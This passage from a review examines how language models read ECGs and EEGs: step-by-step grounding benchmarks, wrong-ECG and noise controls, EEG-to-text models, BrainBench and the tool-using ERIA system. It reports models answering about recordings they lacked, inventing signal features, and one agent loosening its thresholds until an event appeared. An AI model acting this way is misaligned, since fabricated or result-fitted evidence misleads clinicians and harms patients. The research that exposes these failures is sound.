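3. **Grounding.** Which of several time segments contains the evidence? The wrong options include a P wave, a T wave and a stretch outside the QRS complex. The model must then choose the duration from five ranges: 120 to 130 ms, three more steps of 10 ms, and above 160 ms.
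4. **Diagnostic decision.** Do the findings so far establish the diagnosis? The model can answer yes, no or "further findings are required". The last option is correct, because other conditions also widen the QRS complex.

The model then answers the same kinds of question about the S waves, the upright QRS complex and the notched R wave. The correct decision becomes "yes" only after the notch. Not counting the opening question, this case has 19 questions, compared with a benchmark average of about 11.

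Oh and colleagues score the answers in two main ways. "Completion" is the share of cases in which the model answers every question in the chain correctly. "Depth" is how far it gets through the four steps for each finding, from 0 to 4. In their example, an imaginary model finds the right QRS segment but chooses the wrong duration. It earns one point for the criterion, one for the finding and half a point for the grounding, for a total of 2.5. The test then supplies the correct answers and moves on to the S waves, where the model gets everything right (4 points). The model then wrongly answers that the upright QRS complex is absent (1 point) and chooses the wrong leads for the notch (2 points). Its depth for the case is the average of these four scores, 2.375.

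### Good diagnoses, few complete chains

These are the results for some of the 19 models on PTB-XL:

| Model | Initial diagnosis correct | Whole chain correct | Depth (0 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECG-R1 (after reinforcement learning) | 85.9% | 6.4% | 1.79 |
| GEM | 84.4% | 4.4% | 1.34 |
| PULSE | 81.4% | 3.9% | 1.24 |
| OpenTSLM | 54.2% | 0.7% | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 6.3% | 1.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 6.8% | 2.08 |
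| Random answers | 49.7% | 0.24% | 0.32 |

ECG-R1 was right on 85.9% of the initial diagnoses but completed only 6.4% of the chains. Gemini 3 Flash was much worse at the initial diagnosis, yet it completed slightly more chains. The results on MIMIC-IV-ECG were similar, with ECG-R1 getting 80.4% of the initial diagnoses right and completing 6.1% of the chains. All the models in the table except OpenTSLM completed far more chains than random answering would, so they had some useful ability. But no model in the study completed as many as 7% of the chains on either collection.

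To find out whether people could answer the questions, Oh and colleagues gave 73 of the PTB-XL cases to a general practitioner and an internal medicine specialist. Each got 63 of the initial diagnoses right, and ECG-R1 got 62. The general practitioner completed 41 chains without a mistake (56%), the specialist 52 (71%) and ECG-R1 only 6 (8%). At least 56 of ECG-R1's 62 correct diagnoses therefore had a mistake in the supporting chain.

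Accuracy on each type of question shows where the models went wrong in these 73 cases:

| Question | GEM | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | General practitioner | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the criterion | 60.4% | 85.2% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Is the finding present? | 63.7% | 73.1% | 61.0% | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| Which leads show it? | 48.8% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
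| When does it occur? | 27.5% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| How large is it? | 26.2% | 29.9% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Is the diagnosis established? | 33.0% | 35.7% | 67.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

ECG-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash usually identified what to look for but were much worse at finding it. The questions about time appear to have four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time, and GEM and ECG-R1 did hardly better. On the questions with five size ranges, neither scored far above the 20% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Flash was clearly better than these two at locating waves, but still far behind both doctors.

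These results are hard to reconcile with the 80.6 out of 100 that ECG-R1 received from its LLM judge for ECG feature grounding. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the ECGs and tasks differed, but a model that read its evidence from the trace should have had little trouble telling a QRS complex from a T wave.

### The same questions with the wrong ECG

Oh and colleagues repeated the test once with no ECG and once with an ECG from an unrelated case with a different diagnosis (a mismatched-input test). A hospital could use the same controls before adopting a model.

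| Model (PTB-XL) | Measure | Correct ECG | No ECG | Wrong ECG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEM | Initial diagnosis correct | 84.4% | 55.4% | 54.9% |
| | Whole chain correct | 4.4% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| | Depth | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| ECG-R1 | Initial diagnosis correct | 85.9% | 50.1% | 54.2% |
| | Whole chain correct | 6.4% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| | Depth | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Initial diagnosis correct | 63.7% | 55.1% | 55.5% |
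| | Whole chain correct | 6.8% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| | Depth | 2.08 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

Without the right ECG, the models' initial diagnoses fell to roughly the level of guessing, which is strong evidence that they had used the ECG to make them. But the three models kept 72 to 91% of their depth score across both collections. Some of them were answering questions about a recording they didn't have, as in the mirage effect. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models use an ECG to form an overall impression, but that it helps them little in locating or measuring a finding.

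The 72 to 91% range somewhat overstates how much the models neglect the ECG, because depth also rewards textbook knowledge. Someone who knew every criterion but had no ECG would average 1.5 out of 4 points per finding, with one point for choosing the criterion and half a point from guessing whether the finding was present. A fairer measure is the gain from having the correct ECG rather than none, which was between 0.20 and 0.31 points on PTB-XL. The two doctors reached 3.47 and 3.73 on their subset, so the ECG contained far more information than the models used.

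Even some of the few completed chains may not show that the model read the patient's own ECG. Gemini 3 Flash completed 6.8% of chains with the correct ECG and 5.4% with the wrong one. One likely reason for the small difference is that two unrelated ECGs often lack the same abnormality. If the question is about a long PR interval and neither patient has one, a model can read the wrong ECG and still give the right answer.

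### How much the test format explains

A single mistake ends a chain, so even a good reader will fail many long ones. The left bundle branch block case has 19 questions. If mistakes were independent and each reader matched their average accuracy on each type of question, the general practitioner would have about a 33% chance of answering all 19 correctly, and the specialist about 54%. A low completion rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a serious problem.

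But the length of the chain can't explain most of the gap. By the same calculation, the general practitioner would get through just the first finding, the long QRS duration, 74% of the time, the specialist 86%, and ECG-R1 about 2%. ECG-R1 probably completed mainly shorter chains, such as those where the absence of an important finding rules out the diagnosis early.

The multiple-choice format wasn't the main problem either. In a separate experiment, three models had to supply wave times and measurement values themselves. The researchers accepted a time interval if its overlap with the correct one made up at least half of the total time they covered together. ECG-R1's completion on PTB-XL fell from 6.4% to 5.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 6.8% to 6.3%.

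The answer format does explain much of ECG-R1's low score in another test. Oh and colleagues supplied all the correct findings and asked only for the final diagnosis. On PTB-XL, the accuracy of Hulu-Med, an open medical model with 32 billion parameters, rose from 57.1% to 99.3%, while ECG-R1's fell from 85.9% to 22.6%, below the 33.7% expected from random answers. ECG-R1 often answered "further findings are required" when nothing more was needed, so its low score doesn't show that it is unable to reason from evidence. When the researchers allowed only "yes" or "no", its accuracy was about 90% with all or nearly all of the findings.

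Even then, ECG-R1 sometimes gave the forbidden third answer, in up to 18.3% of responses at one stage of the experiment. Oh and colleagues blame its training on a narrow range of instructions, but say they would need a controlled comparison of prompts to attribute the whole drop to this. The same rigidity probably lowered its completion rate, since every finding ends with that three-way decision, but it can't explain wrong answers about when a wave occurs.

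A more lenient measure of completion does not penalize a wrong decision when the correct answer is that more findings are needed. Under this rule, ECG-R1 still completed only 6.7% of the PTB-XL chains, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 11.3%.

GEM and ECG-R1 may also have been at a disadvantage because they can take both the recorded samples and a picture, but this test appears to have given them only the picture. The samples might have helped them measure intervals. But Jin and colleagues report that ECG-R1 with either input alone still beats GEM with both, so the missing input shouldn't have reduced ECG-R1 to guessing.

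Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors don't always check every criterion. An experienced reader may recognise a bundle branch block at once and stop there. A model could likewise recognise the overall shape without being able to name its parts, so a failed chain doesn't prove that a diagnosis was a lucky guess. But such a model shouldn't present its explanation as the basis for its diagnosis.

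The researchers probably made the test easier by removing noisy recordings, patients with complicated combinations of conditions, and borderline measurements, such as a PR interval of 205 ms. They call the benchmark a test of minimum competence. The specialised models also had an advantage on the initial diagnosis. ECG-R1, for example, had trained on data from both collections.

The researchers ran each model once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The newest general-purpose models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and later versions may do better.

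### Checking a model's own explanation with code

A fixed series of questions may disadvantage a model that can describe an ECG well in its own words. Xu and colleagues instead let models write freely, then checked perception and deduction separately. To check perception, a program extracts each finding from the explanation, such as uneven gaps between beats, and writes code to test it against the recorded signal. To check deduction, a search compares the explanation, with the diagnosis removed, to a database of medical criteria. If the explanation supports the correct diagnosis, the search should find criteria for that diagnosis.

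The researchers tested the perception check on cardiologists' notes from MIMIC-IV-ECG, and it confirmed 83.0% of the findings. When they reversed the notes, for example by changing ST elevation to ST depression, it still fully accepted 12.4% of them. Doctors reviewed a sample of the disagreements and attributed 63% to the software that marks the waves. In some other cases, they unanimously agreed that the cardiologist's note was wrong.

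The check confirmed 56 to 66% of the findings Claude Opus 4.5 cited for hospital diagnoses, but the realistic maximum is closer to 83% than to 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the code for the checks. This is less of a problem than with an LLM judge, because other people can inspect the code and it has to run on the signal.

Xu and colleagues found that leading general-purpose models were good at deduction but seemed to invent features of the signal to fit their answers. Oh and colleagues reached similar results with a very different method. The two studies disagree about models that take the recorded samples as input. Xu and colleagues found that these models perceived the signal well but lacked medical knowledge, whereas OpenTSLM had an average depth of 0.18 in Oh and colleagues' step-by-step test, worse than random answers.

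The reason may be that OpenTSLM, with only 3 billion parameters, couldn't follow a long series of questions. Oh and colleagues saw small models repeat themselves or give irrelevant answers. If that is the reason, its depth score is weak evidence of how well it perceives an ECG. Free writing can instead overstate a model's ability, because the model can choose findings that are easy to get right, such as a regular rhythm, and leave out the difficult ones.

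### Three proposed remedies

Jin and colleagues tried to improve the evidence by using better training text and rewarding the model for citing evidence. Their model, ECG-R1, scored 80.3 for diagnosis accuracy, compared with 74.7 for GEM and 66.1 for PULSE. The four cardiologists also preferred it to GEM, rating it 4.34 out of 5 for freedom from medical errors (GEM scored 3.89) and 4.38 for clinical value (GEM scored 3.84). Their ratings are better evidence than the judge's scores, and they suggest that the textbook procedure produced more accurate reports.

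The reward for evidence seems to have added very little. During that stage of training, ECG-R1's score for diagnosis accuracy rose from 79.3 to 80.3, and its score for feature grounding rose from 79.9 to 80.6. In the step-by-step test on PTB-XL, its depth stayed at 1.79. This isn't surprising, since the reward was based on matching phrases and not on where the waves were. For future versions of PULSE, Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which calibrated measurement software extracts intervals and amplitudes and the model receives them along with the picture.

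Khatibi, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-ECG*, put more structure between the signal and the text. Their system works in four stages:

1. An encoder compresses the ECG into a small set of numerical factors.
2. A Bayesian network, which represents how the factors and diseases depend on one another, calculates the probability of each diagnosis.
3. A search uses the likely diagnoses and the most influential factors to find relevant medical facts.
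4. A language model writes the explanation, and a program checks it against those facts.

With GPT-4 as the writer, the system correctly answered 84% of the questions in Expert-ECG-QA, a set of expert-checked questions about ECGs. ECG-Chat, an earlier system, answered 76% correctly. On PTB-XL, where software matched keywords in the text to diagnosis codes, the system scored 76% and ECG-Chat scored 70%. These scores measure whether the answers and diagnoses are right, not whether the cited evidence is in the trace.

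The researchers also report a "hallucination rate" of only 0.05 to 0.06, about half of ECG-Chat's. But the formula doesn't measure what the name suggests:

hallucination rate = 1 − (retrieved facts that match the explanation / all retrieved facts)

If the search returns four facts about heart attacks and the explanation repeats all four, the rate is 0, even if the explanation also describes an ST elevation that the patient doesn't have. An accurate explanation that uses only two of the facts has a rate of 0.5. The system rewrites explanations with a rate above 0.5, so it partly optimises the number that the researchers report. The low rate shows that the explanations stay close to the retrieved facts, which is useful, but it isn't evidence that they are grounded in the ECG.

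The factors don't solve this either. The encoder learns them by reconstructing the waveform, and that training objective doesn't tie any particular factor to a measurement such as the QT interval. A doctor told that a diagnosis depended on one of these factors would have no obvious place to look on the trace.

Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-LLM*, trained their model on much more data, using the recorded voltages of 679,112 ECGs and over five million questions and answers. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote most of the questions and answers from structured patient records, without receiving the waveform. The records included ECG measurements, which software had already converted into categories, and, for some patients, heart scan results.

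On yes-or-no questions about specific ECG findings, ECG-LLM was right 76.7% of the time on PTB-XL and 81.1% on MIMIC-IV-ECG, compared with majority-class baselines of 67.7% and 66.5%. For complete left bundle branch block, it was right 100% and 93% of the time, respectively. When it had to list every relevant finding, its answer was entirely correct in only 38% and 20% of cases. The researchers say it is still weak on exact intervals and the location of damage, which is similar to the grounding problems in the step-by-step test.

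The researchers also compared the model's answers with ultrasound scans of 5,442 patients, a far better reference standard than machine-written text. ECG-LLM found 75% of the patients with a thickened left ventricle, with a specificity of about 95%, calculated from the published figures. It found 78% of those with weak pumping function but raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was 77.4%, lower than the 82.3% it would have scored by always answering "no". To judge the free-text reports, the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, the same model that had written most of the training answers.

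A correct answer about the ventricle's thickness doesn't give a doctor any evidence to check. GPT-OSS-20B had instructions to present scan results as findings an ECG could reveal, without mentioning the scan. ECG-LLM may have learned a real statistical link between the waveform and muscle thickness, but its wording can make an inference sound like an observation.

Selivanov and colleagues checked whether the model relies on the ECG. When given no ECG, it responded with a request for the trace instead of a diagnosis. When given random noise instead, it produced answers that made no clinical sense. Both results are encouraging, but the researchers give no counts. Noise is also easy to distinguish from a heartbeat, so substituting another patient's ECG would be a harder test of whether the answers depend on the details of the trace.

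## EEG analysis: reading the signal directly or through software tools

A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and fits on one page. A routine EEG usually lasts at least 20 minutes, and the report has to cover all of it. Sameh, Kuruppu and colleagues (2026), in *ERIA*, worked with hospital reports by epilepsy specialists who followed the guideline of the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society. These reports have eight parts:

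| Part | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Technical information | Length, electrodes and quality of the recording |
| Background activity | The ongoing rhythms, and whether they are normal |
| Activation procedures | The response to flashing lights or fast breathing |
| Sleep | Whether the patient became drowsy or slept |
| Interictal activity | Abnormal discharges between seizures, such as spikes |
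| Ictal activity | Seizures during the recording |
| Impression | Normal or abnormal, with the main findings |
| Clinical correlation | What the findings mean for this patient |

The parts of an EEG interpretation depend on one another. Slow waves are normal in a sleeping adult but can indicate disease in an awake one, so the reader must know the patient's state before judging the background. A spike lasts less than a tenth of a second and can still change the impression, so it isn't safe to read only a few samples of the recording.

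The amount of data is also a problem. With 19 electrodes and 250 samples per second, 20 minutes of EEG contain 5.7 million values, 95 times as many as a ten-second ECG. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an overnight sleep recording to test language models. Its 19 channels, sampled 200 times per second for 7.33 hours, contain about 100 million values and would fill 2,640 pages at ten seconds per page. The language model in ERIA can take in 65,536 tokens at once. Even if each value needed only one token, the model could take in less than 14 seconds of the 20-minute EEG.

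Some developers compress the EEG signal into vectors and train a language model to generate text from them. Others measure the signal with software and give the language model only the results.

### Sentences written from noise

Much of the early work on generating text directly from EEG aimed to turn the brain activity of people who can't speak into sentences, rather than to make diagnoses. Several systems had promising scores. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested an influential design by replacing the EEG with random numbers.

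The recordings came from ZuCo, a public dataset recorded while volunteers read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. For each word a volunteer looked at, the model received 840 numbers giving the strength of eight frequency bands across the scalp. An encoder turned these into vectors, and BART, an existing language model, had to write the sentence the volunteer was reading.

Earlier studies had scored such models with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words before each new word, instead of the words it wrote itself. This is a normal way to train a language model, and PULSE learned its ECG answers this way. In a test, however, teacher forcing reveals much of the answer. One of the film reviews begins "It's not a particularly good film". A model given these words can guess that "but" comes next without any EEG, and if it guesses wrong, it still gets the right word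 before its next guess. Teacher forcing also couldn't be used for a patient who can't speak, because nobody could supply the correct words.

Jo and colleagues trained the model on either EEG or noise, then tested each version on both. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
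| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, while replacing brain activity with noise made almost no difference. Without teacher forcing, the model trained and tested on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for the film review above. The model trained and tested on noise wrote about a man with a degree in political science. Both had learned what a typical Wikipedia biography sounds like. The 14 points that remained without teacher forcing probably came mostly from common words such as "the" and "of".

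One of the three language models in the study, T5, did slightly better with EEG than with noise. After training on EEG, it scored just over one point lower when tested on noise, and the same happened with a second mix of recordings. But a T5 model trained and tested only on noise scored within about a point of the EEG version, so any benefit from the brain signal was tiny.

### Later models without teacher forcing

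*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* changed how researchers test these systems. A 2025 survey, *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning*, calls for noise baselines and for scores both with and without teacher forcing. But removing teacher forcing wasn't enough to solve the problem. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fed noise to GLIM, a newer model built to work without teacher forcing, and it still wrote fluent sentences with the same stock openings, such as "He was" and "The movie".

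Their own model, SemKey, first predicts four properties of the sentence from the EEG: its topic, sentiment, length and how surprising its words are. These predictions then guide the language model, which has to draw on the EEG vectors for each word. When SemKey receives noise, it produces a jumble of words, which is a safer failure because a reader can see that something is wrong. The sentences it writes from real EEG may still be inaccurate. Part of its success may also come from the topic being fairly easy to predict, since it is always either a film review or a biographical or factual text.

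Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on ZuCo and again found no significant difference between EEG and noise. They suspected the data were part of the problem, because an EEG changes from day to day and ZuCo has no repeated readings of the same sentence by the same person. They therefore recorded two volunteers over eight days as the volunteers silently recalled sentences, repeating each sentence 4 or 16 times.

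The similarity between these recordings depended mainly on who was thinking and when. By the researchers' measure, two recordings of one person on different days had a similarity of 18.3% for the same sentence and 17.7% for different sentences, so the sentence had only a slight effect. Between the two volunteers, the similarity was 14.3% for the same sentence and 14.8% for different ones, so that effect did not carry over from one person to the other.

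With the repeated sentences, the best model's EEG vectors had a correlation of 0.17 with the vectors of the correct text, compared with 0.07 for noise. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that decoding is feasible. One weakness of the comparison is that the noise scores for all eight models are identical on ZuCo and on the new data to two decimal places, so the researchers may have carried them over instead of repeating the noise test. When the models had to write sentences, EEG input scored only about 0.1 to 0.2 BLEU-1 points higher than noise. The researchers roughly estimate that matching machine translation would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence.

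### BrainBench: answers checked against calculated values

A clinical EEG contains much stronger patterns than the trace of a sentence, and software can measure many of them. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, BrainBench (August 2026), tests whether language models can carry out such measurements. It has 172 tasks and about 4,100 test cases from 17 datasets, in four groups:

- **Foundational analysis** covers general operations, such as filtering, comparing channels and measuring frequency bands.
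- **Sleep assessment** covers sleep stages, awakenings, breathing and oxygen levels.
- **Neurocognitive assessment** covers emotion, mental workload and fatigue.
- **Physiological integration** combines EEG with other signals, such as eye movements or blood oxygen in the brain.

For each task, the researchers wrote a script that calculates the correct answer from the same recording the model receives. The simplest example asks for relative alpha power. The script filters the EEG channels, calculates this ratio for each one and averages the results:

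relative alpha power = power from 8 to 13 cycles per second / power from 0.5 to 40 cycles per second × 100%

A model can't easily guess such a number from the wording of the question, which gives BrainBench some of the protection of a noise control. But the script's answer is correct only for its exact method, which includes details the instruction doesn't mention, such as calculating the power from four-second stretches of signal. Other reasonable choices would give slightly different results, so the benchmark accepts answers within a margin, which is 5 or 10% of the correct value in the published examples.

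Other tasks are easier to get right without reading the signal. Many require choosing between only two or three labels, and Zhou and colleagues give no majority-class baseline. About 6% of the cases are knowledge questions with no recording. Another 45 are questions about a missing file, a missing channel or a time after the recording ends, and the correct response is to point this out, as with the mirage effect.

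Models can answer in free text. A second language model extracts the numbers and labels for scoring, and its extractions matched an audit in 99.1% of 10,250 cases. Other language models judge the explanations that some tasks require.

### Free code or controlled tools

Each of the 13 models worked in two ways. In CodeAct, the model wrote and ran Python code, then used the output to choose its next step, for up to 20 rounds. In BrainAgent, it could use only prepared tools, such as one that measured band power and one that detected pauses in breathing, but it still had to pick the right tool, channels and settings.

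These are the scores out of 100 for six of the models, with BrainAgent first and CodeAct second:

| Model | Foundational | Sleep | Neurocognitive | Physiological | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5 / 85.0 | 66.4 / 73.5 | 71.3 / 70.0 | 68.6 / 76.5 | 72.0 / 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 77.4 / 54.9 | 73.0 / 59.5 | 74.7 / 61.0 | 69.2 / 53.3 | 73.6 / 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.9 / 75.5 | 70.6 / 69.2 | 72.6 / 63.4 | 65.3 / 71.0 | 71.6 / 69.8 |
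| Qwen3.7 Max | 72.2 / 69.5 | 70.5 / 67.8 | 69.9 / 65.1 | 66.4 / 60.4 | 69.8 / 65.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.2 / 58.6 | 62.8 / 41.6 | 64.9 / 48.6 | 61.1 / 45.8 | 63.5 / 48.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 60.0 / 40.8 | 59.4 / 50.2 | 51.5 / 51.0 | 39.3 / 36.4 | 52.5 / 44.6 |

Eleven of the 13 models did better overall with the prepared tools, but the best result came from Claude Opus 5 writing its own code. Prepared tools seem to help most when a model is likely to make programming mistakes, and to limit a model that can write a better analysis than the tools provide.

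The scores probably understate what these models can do, because the researchers switched off their optional reasoning modes. GPT-5.6 Luna improved when they switched reasoning on, with most of the gain coming at the lowest setting. The newest models in the test date from July 2026, so later ones may also do better.

When the researchers ran the benchmark three times, the group scores were stable, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points. But the scores of 28.6% of individual cases changed between runs with BrainAgent, and 42.3% changed with CodeAct. A hospital would care more about stability in individual cases, since each patient is one.

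### One sleep recording, from instruction to score

Zhou and colleagues describe several failures in detail, all by Claude Opus 5. In one, BrainAgent had to calculate the apnea-hypopnea index from the overnight recording described above. The index is the number of times per hour of sleep that breathing stops (apnea) or becomes shallow (hypopnea).

1. The instruction names the breathing channels, defines the index and supplies a file that gives the sleep stage for every 30 seconds.
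2. The model loads the recording and the 880 sleep stages.
3. It runs a detector on the breathing channels, which returns 130 apneas and 334 hypopneas.
4. A second tool counts 616 stages of sleep, which is 308 minutes or 5.133 hours.
5. The model calculates (130 + 334) / 5.133 = 90.4 events per hour and adds that this indicates a "very severe" disorder.
6. The evaluator compares 90.4 with the correct value, about 32.1, and awards 0 out of 100.

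Only the third step went wrong. The correct index implies about 165 events, but the detector found 464, 2.8 times as many, and the model used that count without checking it. The count isn't obviously wrong, because one event every 40 seconds of sleep does occur in very ill patients. A second, independent detector might have exposed the error, which is a reason to compare detectors in acceptance tests.

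An index of 30 or more is usually classed as severe, so the overcount would not have changed this patient's category. In another patient, the same overcount would raise a true index of 12, which is mild, to 34, which is severe.

The benchmark's scores suggest that detectors like this one are a general bottleneck. With BrainAgent, all 13 models scored between 32.6 and 40.4 on the hard sleep tasks, which include this index, and between 59.2 and 82.2 on the medium ones. If the language model were the main limit on the hard tasks, the stronger models should have scored clearly higher there too. With CodeAct, where each model had to build its own detector, scores ranged from 19.2 to 43.3, and Claude Opus 5 came first.

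The other published failures went wrong at different points:

| Task | System | Mistake | Result | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often did the person look at the centre of the screen? | BrainAgent | Read the share of valid samples as the share of central gazes | 39% instead of about 94% | 35 |
| Which of two conditions raised blood oxygen in the brain more? | CodeAct | Used raw light intensity without converting it to oxygen | Wrong condition | 30 |
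| How long was the longest apnea? | CodeAct | Used a loose threshold and rounded to whole seconds | 34.0 seconds instead of 39.4 | 60 |

In the first case, the model ignored the tool's warning that there were too few valid samples. In the third, the model's own detector found nothing at strict thresholds, so the model loosened them and tried different baselines until an event appeared. It found the right event, but the same approach could detect an apnea in someone who had none. Four selected examples can't show how common each mistake is.

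### ERIA: a language model that never receives the waveform

Most BrainBench tasks call for one or a few results at a time, whereas ERIA writes whole clinical reports. Its language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, is small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, so patient data can stay there. The model requests an analysis of a stretch of the recording, reads the result and decides what to request next. It never receives the EEG samples or a picture of them. When it has enough evidence, it writes the report.

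Seven of its 13 tools perform fixed calculations, such as signal quality, band power and the similarity of the two halves of the brain. One searches a small library of EEG knowledge. The other five are trained detectors:

| Detector | Stretch of EEG | Possible results | Accuracy on public data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 30 seconds | Normal or abnormal | 84.4% |
| Coarse activity | 10 seconds | Background, slowing or seizure-like | 67.5% |
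| Fine events | 2.5 seconds | Background, artefact or seizure-like | 71.0% |
| Sleep and waking | 30 seconds | Six states | 76.3% |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 second | Probability of a discharge | Not given |

These detectors are far from perfect, and their errors add up over long recordings. The detector for epileptiform discharges, the spikes and similar waves that support a diagnosis of epilepsy, examines a new one-second window every quarter of a second, or about 4,800 windows in 20 minutes. Even if it misclassified only one normal window in 1,000, it would raise up to five false alarms in that time. The language model therefore has to select which findings to accept, often by comparing one detector's output with another's.

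Sameh and colleagues improved these decisions without retraining the language model or the detectors. They used an optimiser called GEPA, in which another language model reads ERIA's steps and the criticism of its reports, then rewrites ERIA's instructions. They split 200 recordings with specialists' reports into 50 for improving the instructions, 50 for choosing the best version and 100 for the final test.

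On those 100 recordings, the average score rose from 0.505 to 0.602 out of 1. On the 50 recordings used for selection, the share of cases in which ERIA checked for sleep at the beginning, middle and end rose from 40% to 98%, and it checked signal quality more than twice as often, which suggests that the improvement was more than a change in wording.

### What a score of 0.60 means

The score comes from GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI that compares ERIA's report with the specialist's. Like the judges in the ECG studies, it never receives the recording. It rates seven areas as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or equivalent (1), and leaves out any area that the specialist's report doesn't cover. The total is a weighted average:

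score = Σ (weight × rating) / Σ weight

Background activity has a weight of 0.25, seizures 0.20 and discharges between seizures 0.15. Sleep, focal abnormalities, the overall classification and the impression have 0.10 each. Suppose a report misses the patient's only seizure and therefore also gets the classification and the impression wrong. If everything else is right, it scores 0.60, about the same as ERIA's average. A report with many small, harmless differences could also score 0.60, so the average is a poor guide to how many reports were dangerous.

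A majority-class baseline would make the score easier to interpret. Most routine EEGs contain no seizure, so a standard description of a normal EEG would earn points on many recordings. Sameh and colleagues don't report what that description would score.

The same evaluator supplied the criticism that GEPA used to improve the instructions, so ERIA may have learned partly what this evaluator scores highly. Testing on new recordings doesn't rule that out, but ratings from specialists would. The researchers say that specialists still need to review the reports. They also note that a specialist's report can omit findings, so a correct statement by ERIA may count as an error.

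Another of their experiments shows how unstable such scores can be. CerebraGloss-3B is a small model trained to read pictures of EEG waveforms. Its developers had GPT-5 grade its answers in conversations, and the published score was 4.76. When Sameh and colleagues graded the same answers again with the current version of the procedure, the score was 4.13. The grading software calls whichever version of GPT-5 the provider currently offers, so the model doing the grading may have changed.

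### Traceable numbers and remaining errors

The results don't settle whether tools are better than direct reading. On the foundational tasks of BrainBench, ERIA scored 86.9, slightly more than Claude Opus 5 with its own code (85.0). ERIA already scored 85.9 before GEPA improved its instructions, so most of its score came from the tools, some of which the researchers added for this test. But on 90 ten-second EEG segments, CerebraGloss-3B answered 80.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and ERIA 71.1%. The short segments put ERIA at a disadvantage because several of its tools need longer recordings.

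The stronger argument for tools is that people can find the mistakes. In the sleep recording, an engineer can trace 90.4 back to 464 events, look at the airflow at those times and see that the detector was wrong. Sameh and colleagues describe CELM, a system that turns a long EEG into vectors and writes a clinical report from them. If a statement in that report is wrong, there is no count or threshold to inspect.

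A doctor benefits from this only if the software keeps the intermediate results and someone looks at them. The final report reads equally well whether the detector was right or wrong. The language model can also describe things that no tool has measured. GEPA's improved instructions for ERIA include looking for sleep spindles and K-complexes, two wave patterns typical of sleep, although ERIA has no detector for either. The researchers noticed this and left the instructions unchanged for the test.

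Mistakes are easier to find in tests of prepared tools than in tests of free code, which a model writes afresh for each patient. A faulty detector tends to make consistent mistakes, while free code may use a different threshold every time. Zhou and colleagues suggest using validated tools for steps that affect safety and free code for exploration.

Tools don't remove the need for the noise test either. ERIA's quality check rejects channels that are flat, have too many missing samples or are badly clipped. Random numbers with about the same amplitude as a normal EEG would pass all three checks, and the band-power tool would correctly measure the power of the noise. One of the detectors might label it an artefact, or the language model might write a normal-sounding report about it. Neither Sameh and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report trying this.

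## Generated waveforms that look real but do not match the patient

A doctor can catch a wrong sentence in a report by checking it against the recording. When a model generates the waveform itself, there may be no recording to check it against. How much this matters depends on the task.

| Task | Example | What the output must match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventing a synthetic recording | An ECG with a rare rhythm, for training software | The intended diagnosis, but no real patient |
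| Restoring a damaged recording | Two seconds of ECG lost when an electrode came loose | What this patient's heart did in those two seconds |
| Inferring one signal from another | An ECG generated from a smartwatch's pulse signal | The ECG that electrodes would have recorded from this patient |

Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee (2026), in *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals*, draw a similar distinction and give a good reason to generate synthetic recordings. The public collection PTB-XL has 21,799 ECGs, but only 27 are labeled as supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles. Synthetic examples could fill such gaps, and they involve no real patient who could be misdiagnosed. A realistic shape may be enough for this purpose, as long as the ECG shows the condition on its label. Otherwise, software trained on it will learn the wrong pattern.

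Restoration is riskier. Bao and colleagues warn that a program that cleans up a heart sound recording can also suppress a murmur, leaving the recording cleaner but less useful to a doctor. Similarly, a model that fills a two-second gap in an ECG will probably continue the rhythm on either side, so if the patient had a single premature beat during the gap, the restored ECG won't show it.

### Language models that generate waveforms

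There is little research on language models that generate medical waveforms. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (Han, Beyan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 studies, and fewer than 7% dealt with generating or restoring signals. Of the four such systems it lists, two generate an ECG from a written report, one restores damaged ECGs, and one infers an ECG from another signal.

Auto-TTE comes closest to writing an ECG the way a chatbot writes text. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-ECG*, built it to turn a clinical report into a 12-lead ECG, which they believe nobody had done before. It works in three steps:

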